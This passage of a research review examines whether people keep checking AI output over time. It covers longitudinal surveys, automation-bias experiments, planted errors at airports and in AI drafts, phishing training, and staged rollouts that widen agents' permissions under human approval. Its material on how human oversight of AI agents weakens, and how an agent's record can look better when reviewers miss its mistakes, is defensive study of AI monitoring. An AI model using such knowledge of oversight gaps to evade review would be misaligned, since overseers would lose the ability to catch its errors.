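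## Repeated surveys and panels of AI users

Researchers who question the same people several times can compare each person's early and later practice, which the published usage records rarely allow. They need individual answers because different changes can produce the same averages. Suppose ten people open the sources for an average of 60% of drafts in month one and 50% in month six. Everyone may have dropped by ten points, so the most careful person is still the most careful. Or the five most careful may have dropped from 90% to 30% while the other five rose from 30% to 70%. Early differences last in the first case and reverse in the second.

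### A month of discussing the news with an AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot that could search the web, judged it again, and judged some new items alone. The study began with 105 people, but 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten for failing attention checks, so those who remained were probably more attentive than average.

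The researchers searched the conversations for phrases that signal agreement, such as "that makes sense", and questioning, such as "are you sure". Agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4 (the paper also gives the starting figure as 23.0%). Questioning rose from 12.8% to 17.7%, then fell to 15.6%, and only the initial rise was statistically significant. Rani and colleagues describe a shift from active questioning to passive agreement, but questioning ended higher than it began.

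Agreeing more was also reasonable, because the chatbot was right about nearly everything participants discussed with it. Before the study, the researchers had removed the six news items it misjudged in testing. Participants who simply learned that it was reliable would show the same rise in agreement. The chatbot also came to ask fewer questions and offer more analysis of its own, which gave people more to agree with.

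Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, but when people judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of this fall came from fake items, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had simply become more willing to call everything real, their accuracy on real items should have risen.

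Accuracy at the start of each session, before people talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. If a month with the chatbot had reduced people's skill, this accuracy should have fallen as much as accuracy after the conversations. The steeper fall after the conversations suggests a cause within the session, and Rani and colleagues mention tiredness and short-term dependence on the chatbot. The study had no comparison group doing the same task without AI, so boredom by the third session could explain much of the result.

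The study also gives some evidence on whether early differences between people lasted. The researchers compared what each participant wrote about the chatbot in week 0 and week 4, and sorted all 67 into five types. The table regroups these types by where people started and ended.

| Attitude in week 0 | Sceptical or self-reliant in week 4 | Trusting or reliant in week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical or self-reliant (47 people) | 15 | 32 |
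| Open to the chatbot's help (20 people) | 8 | 12 |

Of the people who started out wary, 32% were wary at the end, compared with 40% of those who started out open. Early attitudes therefore hardly predicted later ones, and on average people became more open to the chatbot. This is evidence against lock-in, at least for attitudes over a month.

The sorting is questionable, though, because Rani and colleagues quote the same answers from one participant, P48, as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence. In week 4, P48 wrote that the chatbot had checked the stories, "so I was fairly passive in this process". P48 could be complaining about the chatbot or describing relying on it. Another problem is that the answers are about people's opinions of the chatbot, and someone can come to like a tool without checking it less.

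### A shared workflow at one institute

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times in about six months. The share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. The share who followed a workflow the researchers call "Think, Internet, ChatGPT, Further processing" rose from 14.3% in the first wave to 39.1% in the third.

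The samples were small, with 21 people in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, so the rise in the shared workflow was from three people to nine. Some people left between waves and others joined, so the nine may include all of the original three or none of them. These percentages therefore can't show whether anyone kept or changed an early practice. The researchers ran no statistical tests and call their findings exploratory.

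It is also unclear how much checking the workflow involves. People searched the internet before they asked ChatGPT, so the search was not a check on its answer, although what they had read may have helped them notice a mistake. "Further processing" could mean testing the answer or just tidying it up.

Respondents also tried four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, respondents' belief that their answer was right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 points, and their confidence that they could prove it was 13.8 points lower than that belief. They were overconfident, but they seem to have partly recognised that they could not verify their answers.

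Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in working with AI is moving from producing answers to verifying them. The results for the four problems fit this, but they mostly show an effect of problem difficulty. People can reasonably feel less able to prove the answer to a harder problem without having become less able to prove answers after six months of using AI. To show such a decline, researchers would need to give the same people equally hard problems in each wave.

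### Falling willingness to delegate

The main evidence against growing reliance is a study that surveyed more than 1,000 people in the United States six times over ten months. According to a summary by the podcast network WRKdefined, participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. Willingness to delegate fell markedly for personal tasks but stayed fairly stable for professional writing. People who trusted AI more, saw it as more humanlike or felt more positive about it were more willing to delegate and disclose.

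This is almost certainly the panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute. IWM's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* covers six waves of a US sample, surveyed every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* lists willingness to delegate tasks and disclose information among the project's main topics. Ehrhardt's conference abstract about the panel, *From Creepiness to Delegation*, reports a sample of 1,007 people in the first wave and 434 in the sixth.

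Willingness to delegate fell over the ten months, whereas it should have risen if familiarity alone made people rely on AI. WRKdefined's summary interprets the fall as calibration, meaning that people learned what AI was good for. This would be a form of updating, and it fits the stable willingness to delegate professional writing. However, AI models improved a great deal between September 2024 and July 2025, so people who considered only reliability should have become more willing to delegate. People may instead have decided to do personal tasks themselves, however well an AI could do them.

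The public mood is another possible explanation. In Gallup surveys, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. People who have heard a lot of bad news about AI may say they are less willing to use it even if they haven't seen it make more mistakes.

The summary gives no effect sizes, so the decline in willingness may be small. More than half of the panel had also left by the last wave. The measured decline would be too small if people who disliked AI were more likely to leave, and too large if enthusiasts were.

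People's reports of how much they delegate may also differ from their behavior. Polls in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) show daily personal use of AI rising from 14% of US adults in April 2025 to 21% in November, and daily professional use rising from 15% to 23%. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 825,000 interactions donated by 300 ChatGPT users, who disclosed personal data more often over time. Both samples differ from the panel's, and people who donate their chat logs are presumably less concerned about privacy than most. Still, these findings make it risky to infer from the panel that people were actually delegating less to AI.

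*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cites recent longitudinal studies that found the opposite trend even in people's stated willingness to delegate, which rose as AI improved. It also warns that stated preferences may not match what people decide during a task.

None of this directly measures checking. If a member of the policy team stopped using AI for personal letters, kept using it for briefing notes, and checked those notes less every month, her answers would still match the panel's results.

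Ehrhardt's planned analysis is well suited to studying updating, but not lock-in. It subtracts each person's average from her answers and tests whether the remaining ups and downs predict what she does next, for example whether a rise in trust leads to more delegation. This deals with Heckman's problem, because a lifelong enthusiast's high average is removed. But if someone's first months with AI had permanently raised or lowered her willingness to delegate, that effect would be part of her average and would be removed too.

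Researchers could compare the 434 remaining participants' first and last answers to look for lasting differences. But the first wave took place almost two years after ChatGPT's release, when many participants were long past their early period of AI use.

### Professionals followed for longer

Professionals who use one AI system for months resemble the policy team more closely than survey panels do. De Jong describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues (2025) in which logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system even though they recognised it was imperfect. Their trust seemed to depend on the system's transparency and consistency, and on their own values.

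A learning trap does not easily explain the experts' rise in trust, because they knew that the system made mistakes. They may have learned where it failed and sensibly trusted it elsewhere, or they may have got used to mistakes that they should have kept correcting. The rise in trust alone can't show which happened.

In the longest study of specialists, Ehsan and colleagues spent a year studying cancer specialists who used AI. According to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), the study suggests that immediate improvements in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment. A specialist might therefore keep checking AI output at the same rate, which would look like a lasting good habit, while recognising fewer and fewer of the errors.

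An average loss of expertise doesn't show whether the specialists who questioned the AI most at first lost less than the others. De Jong cites a study of chess players by Riedl and Bogert that comes closer to answering this. In that study, how players chose to engage with AI feedback determined whether they improved or stagnated. But players who seek out useful feedback may already be keener to learn, so this isn't good evidence that an early habit caused the later difference.

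People's independent judgments can also drift towards the AI's. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* reports six studies, each with three sessions, in which people rated companies' credit with advice from an AI that outperformed them. As they gained experience, their initial estimates moved closer to the AI's advice, probably because they were learning from its more accurate ratings. However, people who check an AI by comparing its answer with their own will then find fewer disagreements to investigate, and will be less likely to notice mistakes they have learned from it.

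Some evidence suggests that early practice changes over time. Suh and colleagues cite research by Kobiella and others, who returned to a group of knowledge workers after a year and found that they had moved from experimenting with AI to using it more selectively. Using AI more selectively could include checking its output selectively, but it doesn't have to.

Suh and colleagues' follow-up has the design closest to a carry-over test. In a 2024 experiment, 89 people were assigned a chatbot to use for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, to talk about social and emotional matters. Another 60 used AI as they normally would. A year after the experiment ended, 114 of the 149 answered a survey. The researchers wanted to know who had developed problematic use, meaning use that is hard to regulate and interferes with other parts of life. People who had stronger motives for using AI when the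 experiment ended reported more problematic use a year later.

Here, an early difference between people predicted a later one. But the motives were not assigned, so they may reflect lasting differences in personality or circumstances. Problematic use also has little to do with checking. Still, 77% of the participants came back after a year, which is encouraging for anyone planning a carry-over test.

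### What people can't report about their own checking

Such a test would have to measure checking directly, because people are poor judges of how well they check. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who relied on AI advice became more confident in the AI and themselves. They gave more detailed answers, but did not check the AI's output thoroughly and missed key information. De Jong cites similar findings by Fernandes and colleagues, whose participants did better with AI but overestimated their accuracy. Similarly, the programmers who missed hidden defects felt confident in their work.

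The MIT study shows how a survey that asked only whether people had learned to check AI output could record a success while their measured accuracy fell. In week 0, one participant, P17, denied that the chatbot had taught him or her anything. By week 4, P17 credited it with teaching the habit of cross-referencing "many credible sources". Rani and colleagues place P17 among 18 people whose confidence in the AI grew, and contrast this group's reports of learning with the fall in accuracy. That fall is an average for all 67 participants, so some of the 18 may really have improved.

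Inaccurate self-reports would matter less in a panel if each person's error stayed the same. Someone who always overstates her checking by 20 percentage points will still report a ten-point fall correctly. But the error could grow with experience if people judge their own checking against their colleagues'. Suppose a policy adviser opens all five sources behind a draft in her first week and rates her checking as 4 out of 5. By week thirty she opens only one, but her colleagues open none, so she still feels careful and gives herself another 4. Her ratings suggest that the habit has lasted, although she has stopped doing most of the checking.

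Comparing survey answers with usage logs would expose some of the drift in what respondents mean by their answers. Asking how many sources they opened for their last draft would also help, because that number means the same thing in week thirty as in week one. Respondents still could not report errors they never noticed.

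## Trials of training and planted errors

Panels and usage records track the practices people develop on their own. In a training trial, researchers try to change those practices and measure how long the change lasts. The most direct measurements of checking come from trials that predate generative AI and follow people for only a few hours. Studies of workplace training against phishing (fraudulent emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password) follow people for much longer, with mostly disappointing results.

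### Meeting failures during training

The simplest way to prepare new users is to warn them that the system makes mistakes. Psychologists in Berlin tested whether letting people experience a mistake works better. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) discusses the experiment, which Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008. Its 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis and suggested a repair. Participants could accept the diagnosis at once or first open readings, such as tank levels and gas flows, that would confirm or contradict it. The researchers measured checking by how many of these readings participants opened.

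During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen failures checked significantly more afterwards. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, five participants (21%) still followed it, which is too few to show whether the training made this mistake less likely.

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues was larger, with 88 engineering students, and came close to testing carry-over. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave either five correct diagnoses in half an hour or 20 in about two hours, before a final wrong one. The other half had the same sequence without the early failure.

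Among students who worked for two hours, those who had encountered the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap showed no sign of closing. Trust fell sharply after the early failure but then slowly recovered. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No early failure | Early failure |
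|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The difference in the totals is statistically significant, but nearly all of it comes from students who had worked for half an hour. After two hours, the groups differed by one person. These numbers are too small to show whether the benefit lasted or faded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour. The evidence here supports that claim for checking over about two hours, but less clearly for catching errors.

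The two groups had seen different evidence, so the lasting gap in checking isn't necessarily lock-in. Someone who started with the belief in the learning-trap example, an expected error rate of 5%, would expect 4.9% after one early failure and 20 correct diagnoses, but 2.5% after 20 correct diagnoses alone. It would be reasonable for someone who had seen the failure to check more.

Students could open the readings without noticing what they showed. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen.

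### Practice with one kind of failure

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a companion experiment with 24 participants that varied exposure to a different failure, missed alarms. During training, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults that one group met, but worked perfectly for a second group. The researchers warned both groups that the aid might fail.

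When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the people who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. At the second missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the second had from training. But an undetected fault in this simulation soon pushes the system into a critical state, which is hard to overlook. An untrained policy team might not catch up this way, because the errors it misses can more easily stay unnoticed.

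The training did not improve a different kind of checking, verifying the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings, and 74% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, with no real difference between the groups. By analogy, staff who practise finding invented citations will probably get better at that, but not at noticing that a draft leaves out an important caveat.

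According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid too readily. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Experiencing one kind of failure made people less prone to the bias when that kind of failure recurred, at least for a while, but some people still followed wrong advice.

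### How planted errors work

Planted errors let people go on meeting failures after training ends. Airports have the most experience with them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works for the officers who screen X-ray images of baggage:

1. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. At the airport they studied, this happened with 2.9% of images.
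2. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious.
3. The system immediately reveals whether it had added a threat.
4. It records a hit or a miss for that screener.
5. The fake disappears, and the screener inspects the real bag again.

In an office, software could change one figure in an AI draft, wait for the reviewer to sign off, then show the reviewer the change and restore the original. It would need to record every planted error and keep the draft from leaving the team until the error was corrected, so that a false figure didn't reach a minister.

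Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the planted threats. Planted errors can therefore measure a real ability to catch threats.

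It is less clear that the fakes improve that ability. Airports use them partly because people tend to overlook things they rarely see, and fakes make threats less rare. But the study had no comparison group that worked without fakes. Screeners' average score rose over the four years, which could reflect better skills or just familiarity with the stored images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year. The fakes also never stopped, so the study couldn't test whether vigilance would last without them. In the hospitals that switched off their monitoring, handwashing declined.

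### How many planted errors a score needs

A score based on a few planted errors is mostly luck. Researchers express this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a similar test k times as long has reliability R:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the airport, 93 planted threats per screener in the first half-year gave scores with a reliability of 0.7. Reaching 0.9 would take about 360 per screener. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining.

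Each member of the policy team reads about five drafts a week. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, each would meet a planted error about once every seven weeks and would need some 12 years to meet 93. A programmer who reviews 50 suggestions a day would meet that many in about 13 weeks. A small team can therefore use planted errors for practice and pool the results to estimate roughly how the group is doing, but it shouldn't use them to rank its members.

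### What people may learn from planted errors

When errors are planted, people can learn to spot signs of the planting instead of the errors themselves. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search a set of images that included 600 with planted threats. About one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. These odd angles made threats easier to find, but Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without them the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

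Fakes that were too easy to spot caused a bigger distortion. Detection was about ten percentage points lower when the researchers left out the simplest bags, and a real smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered one. The equivalent mistake with AI drafts would be to plant misspelt names and absurd percentages when the real errors are plausible claims that the cited source does not support. Staff would get good scores but search for the wrong things. The Berlin experiments suggest that practice on easy errors would do little to help staff find the harder kind. A better source of planted errors is the team's own record of real mistakes.

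Finding a planted error could also end the search too early. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system says it contains no fake. A reviewer who has found the planted error in a draft may likewise assume there are no others and stop reading. This is a good reason to copy the airport's second inspection.

Planted errors also make a tool look worse than it is. If 2% of drafts contain a real error and software adds one to another 3%, a careful reader finds errors in 5%. Anthis and colleagues found that people who saw more errors were less willing to use an AI tool, so a team that can't tell planted errors from real ones may drop a useful system. Revealing each planted error solves this problem but creates another, because a sensible reader will then discount the planted errors and conclude that the real error rate is still only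 2%. If she keeps checking, it will be for practice or to avoid missing the next planted error, since the planted errors have taught her nothing new about the tool.

### Planted errors in AI output

Researchers have so far planted errors in AI output mainly to measure how much people rely on it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people listed unusual uses for a paperclip with help from an AI. Half of the AI's suggestions were impossible, such as slicing a loaf of bread, and the researchers counted how many of these each person submitted. Anthropic planted dangerous commands for a similar purpose. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues received something closer to training. They saw which hidden defects they had missed and caught more in a second round, but that round took place in the same session. There seems to be no published trial that trains people with planted AI errors and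 tests their checking weeks later.

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, October 2026) makes some predictions about what such a trial would find. It proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly through the checks they make themselves, whatever prompted those checks. It also assumes that people revise what they are told about an AI's accuracy by the same formula that Biswas and colleagues used as a benchmark, so a warning loses weight as they see more answers. Suppose a trainer says that the AI is right 90% of the time, and the warning counts as much as 20 answers. After 80 correct answers in a row, the estimate is 98%, and most of the warning's effect has gone. The memory of a failure in the first week would lose weight in the same way, which is an argument for repeating the experience. Trattner supports the theory with simulations, not data.

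Trattner also describes an exercise that people can't complete by copying the AI. The trainee sees a claim, the evidence and the AI's verdict, and must say which change in the evidence would change the right answer. For instance, if a trial of a sports drink studied only trained athletes, the AI may correctly say that it proves nothing about people who rarely exercise. The trainee has to recognize that a trial in that group would settle the question. Trainees have to check the evidence even when the AI is right, so the exercise doesn't depend on planted errors.

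### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to have people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt automatic acceptance. In the best-known test, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), people made decisions about nutrition with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. De Jong reports that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on average, but mostly among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

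Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. In de Jong's own experiments, people engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to work out the answer and otherwise relied on the AI. But people most need protection from a wrong answer when they can't easily work out the right one themselves.

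The method may not teach people much, either. Trattner describes experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) on judging the nutrients in meals. People who decided first, then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. Those who got the explanation without a recommendation learned from it.

Answering first also takes time and can frustrate users. If writing down an answer took five minutes per draft, a team with 40 drafts a week would spend more than three hours doing so. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. De Jong adds that experts may find it tedious to wait for advice they could have judged directly. Answering first for a whole briefing note would mean writing the note, which defeats the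 purpose of the tool. The method suits short judgments better, such as whether a policy is lawful or roughly what it will cost.

Nobody seems to have spent a month requiring people to answer before seeing the AI's answer, then dropped the requirement and checked whether they still formed their own view.

### How long phishing training lasts

Phishing training is the closest thing to a long-running trial of planted errors at work. An employer sends staff a fake phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation for eight months. They randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message after clicking.

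Training lowered the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points on average, but the choice of email mattered far more. In the control group, 1.6% of people fell for a fake message about an Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about holiday policy. So if a team catches more planted errors each month, its manager should first check whether the errors have become easier to spot.

Staff completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. Those who completed an interactive session were less likely to fail later, but they had chosen to complete it and may have been more careful to begin with.

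The employer also required a general security course once a year, which let Ho and colleagues test directly whether the effect of training faded. Staff who had taken the course within the past month failed about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier. Because there was no clear benefit even in the first month, the training seems never to have worked, rather than to have worn off. In earlier studies that used quizzes, scores improved at first, but the gain disappeared after one to five months.

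Other field trials conflict on whether simulated phishing helps. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), which followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months, those who received training failed more often than those who did not. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found a small benefit among 4,554 employees over six weeks, but an email that only warned of consequences worked as well as the training material. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder rather than the content, and that people fall for phishing through inattention more than ignorance.

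If that is right, we should expect a reminder's effect to fade, and the remedy is to send another. Frequency may explain part of the contrast with airports. The healthcare staff got about one fake email a month, whereas the average screener encountered 345 planted threats in half a year, or more than 50 a month.

Some training in judgment lasts. Trattner cites studies in which school lessons or a podcast taught people rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, and the rules still helped a year later. The training taught people things they had not known, such as why a comparison group matters, and they may retain knowledge of how to check longer than they keep remembering to do it.

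### What a first month can include

The table gives the longest follow-up for each method.

| Method | Longest follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting failures in training | About two hours | More checking, and fewer people followed wrong advice |
| Planted threats at airports | Four years of continuous use | Scores predict detection of real items; effect after planting stops unknown |
| Planted errors in AI output | One study session | Catch rate rose after people saw what they had missed |
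| Answering first | Usually one session | Less overreliance on average, with exceptions |
| Simulated phishing with training | 15 months | Small benefit in two trials, harm in the longest |
| Lessons in judging treatment claims | One year | Still helped |

On this evidence, the first month should include practice with failures, because a warning alone did less in both Berlin experiments. Each person should meet every kind of error that matters for the job and see an explanation of any they miss. At the airport's rate this would take years, so errors have to be much more frequent at first. If one draft in five contained a planted error, each member of the policy team would meet about four in a month of 20 drafts. Staff also need time in the working day to read the explanations, or they will probably close them as quickly as the hospital employees did.

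The first month is also a good time to teach methods of checking, such as tracing a figure to its source or asking whether the people in a study resemble those in the claim. Of everything taught in onboarding, these methods are the most likely to last without much reinforcement. Having people answer before they see the AI's output is worth trying for a few short, consequential judgments, but the evidence doesn't justify requiring it for everything.

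None of the trials shows that a careful first month keeps people checking in month six, and the Volvo drivers who had learned about their system's limits lost their early caution within the month. Planted errors should therefore continue after onboarding, at a lower rate and with new examples replacing familiar ones. A new version of the tool may fail in ways that nobody has practised catching, so even staff who did well in the first round should practise again.

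## Staged rollouts, defaults and rules on human oversight

Organisations seldom give everyone a new AI system with full powers at once, so most have some control over their staff's early experience with it. They can stage a rollout by user group, starting with a few people; by task risk, starting with work in which mistakes do little harm; or by permissions, starting with a system that can advise but not act. How each choice affects checking depends on whether lock-in, decay or updating occurs.

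| Staged by | Under lock-in | Under decay | Under updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| User group | Each group keeps the practice it starts with | The first group declines first, which warns the rest | Later groups haven't seen the errors that the first group saw |
| Task risk | Light checking of safe tasks carries over to risky ones | Attention has already fallen when the risky tasks arrive | People learn an error rate that is too low for the risky tasks |
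| Permissions | Reflexive approval continues as the agent's powers grow | Months of routine approvals wear attention down | People see fewer of the agent's actions at each stage, so they learn less |

### Pilots and the staff who follow them

Suppose the policy team's department first gives the drafting tool to 20 volunteers. Two trainers go through the week's mistakes with them every Friday, and the volunteers check most of what the tool writes. The department then gives the tool to 400 more people, who did not volunteer, but keeps the same two trainers. Each trainer now has about 200 users instead of ten.

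Even if close reading remains the norm among the volunteers, most of the new teams have nobody to learn it from. In Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, newcomers picked up a norm by joining a group that already had it. The department could put a pilot member in each new team and ask that person to explain why they open the sources.

The pilot may also overstate how well its own members will keep checking AI output. Weekly sessions with a trainer are a kind of supervision, and the hospitals' gains in handwashing disappeared when monitoring stopped. A catch rate measured two months after the trainers leave would be a better guide to the main rollout than one measured while they are still there.

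A big advantage of staging by user group is that it can show why checking changes. Suppose the department draws lots to decide which offices start in January, April and July. By August, they all use the same version of the tool. If the January offices then check less than the later ones, the cause could be decay or updating, but not the current version's quality or the keenness of volunteers. If the department also drew lots to make half of the January offices check everything for their first month, the rollout could test whether that early checking carries over, at little extra cost.

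### Starting with low-risk tasks

Starting with low-risk tasks limits the damage while nobody yet knows how the tool fails, but it may also teach people that checking is unnecessary. Suppose 0.5% of drafts on routine topics contain a serious error, compared with 5% of drafts on sensitive ones. An adviser who starts with the belief from the learning-trap example checks 200 routine drafts and finds one error. If she assumes the tool has a single error rate, she now estimates it at 2/220, or 0.9%.

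She then moves to sensitive drafts. Even if she checks every one, her estimate will take 140 drafts, or 28 weeks at five a week, to reach 2.5%, half the true rate. If she has already stopped checking, she won't learn about the higher rate at all.

A more careful adviser would keep separate estimates for the two kinds of draft, and some people surely do. But the bidders studied by Anthis and colleagues valued an AI tool about equally whether it had failed on simple or complex diagrams. Higher stakes are also a reason to check even when errors seem rare, but an adviser in the habit of skimming may not stop to think about the stakes.

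The department could keep most of the benefit of starting with low-risk drafts by planting errors in them of the kinds that occur in sensitive drafts. It could also treat the first sensitive drafts as another early period, with new practice and explanations.

### Widening an agent's permissions

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles for the user of an agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that developers can choose the user's role independently of the agent's capability. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents in companies, has a similar scale, which runs from an agent confined to a test environment to one that carries out whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring. It recommends that most companies begin with agents that only retrieve and summarise information, or that need human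 approval before they act.

Each step in a staged rollout changes how people check the agent's work. While the agent can only summarise, they read its text. Once it can prepare actions, they approve or refuse requests, and once it can act alone, they look at results. People repeat a single quick response by far the most at the approval stage. An organisation that keeps its staff at this stage for a year out of caution may therefore be training them to click "approve".

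As with standing permissions, long experience at one stage is also limited evidence about the next.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds gaps in a company's data. The agent could fix them alone, but a person must approve risky steps such as a backfill job, which reprocesses past data and can corrupt other records that depend on it. The paper also allows a stricter version in which the agent only recommends a repair and a person carries it out. This is slower, but it may keep people more involved. When driving was partly automated, drivers who still had to steer were no more distracted than in manual driving, although the comparison included very few drivers.

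### A gate for moving between stages

Guidance on staged rollouts mostly bases the move to the next stage on the agent's record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. It advises organisations that deploy agents to match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) likewise ties each increase in autonomy to demonstrated reliability. Basing these decisions on the agent's record is sensible, but an agent's reliability doesn't show that people would catch its remaining mistakes.

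An agent's record can improve because people check its work less. Suppose an agent makes 40 mistakes in every 1,000 actions and the company counts only the mistakes that its staff report. When staff catch 80% of them, the recorded error rate is 3.2%. When they catch only 20%, it falls to 0.8%. The agent appears four times as reliable, so the company relaxes its approval rules while its staff are missing most of the mistakes.

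*READY or Not* (2026) proposes a better test, which assesses an agent together with its oversight policy, the rules for when the agent may act alone and when a person steps in. The test selects the cheapest policy that meets the company's requirements for reliability and risk, freezes it, and tries it on held-out cases. But this happens before deployment, when reviewers may be more alert than they will be six months in, so a company has to test again at that point to find out how well the policy works then.

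Planted errors provide a test that can be repeated. Suppose staff catch 40 of 50. The catch rate is 80%, but a sample of 50 leaves a lot of room for luck. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With an observed catch rate of 80% in a sample of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89% (95% Wilson interval).

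A department might therefore move to the next stage only if the bottom of the interval is at least 70%, which would require staff to catch at least 42 of the 50 errors. But a group whose true catch rate is 80% would do this only about 31% of the time, so the rule would usually hold back a group that deserved to pass. If the department accepts 40 out of 50, that group passes 58% of the time and a group with a true rate of 70% passes 8% of the time, so 50 errors are too few to separate the two groups reliably.

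Detecting a decline takes more errors still, because both measurements are uncertain. For a fall from p₁ to p₂, with p̄ as the average of the two, the number of planted errors needed in each period is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The figure 0.84 gives 80% power, so the comparison will detect a real fall of that size four times out of five. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% requires about 82 planted errors in each period, and detecting a fall from 80% to 70% requires about 294. The table shows how long it would take to plant 82 errors if each team has eight advisers who each handle five drafts a week.

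| Who is tested | Drafts with a planted error | Planted errors per week | Weeks to plant 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 1 in 5 | 1 | 82 |
| One team | 1 in 5 | 8 | 10 |
| One team | 1 in 20 | 2 | 41 |
| One team | 2.9%, as at the airport | 1.2 | 71 |
| Ten teams | 1 in 20 | 20 | 4 |

A single team must either plant errors very often or wait most of a year for each measurement. Planting an error in every fifth draft probably changes the behaviour the team wants to measure, because people who keep finding errors stay alert. If the team waits 41 weeks, the tool will almost certainly have changed by then.

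If ten teams pool their results, each can plant errors rarely and they will still have an answer within a month. But pooling can hide a bad team. If nine teams catch 85% of errors and the tenth catches 35%, the average is 80%. Results from the same person also tend to be similar, so showing 82 errors to three people gives less information than showing 82 to 40 people, but the formula treats the two as equal. The errors also need to be equally difficult in both periods, which the department can arrange by drawing them at random from one collection.

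### Claude Code's change of default

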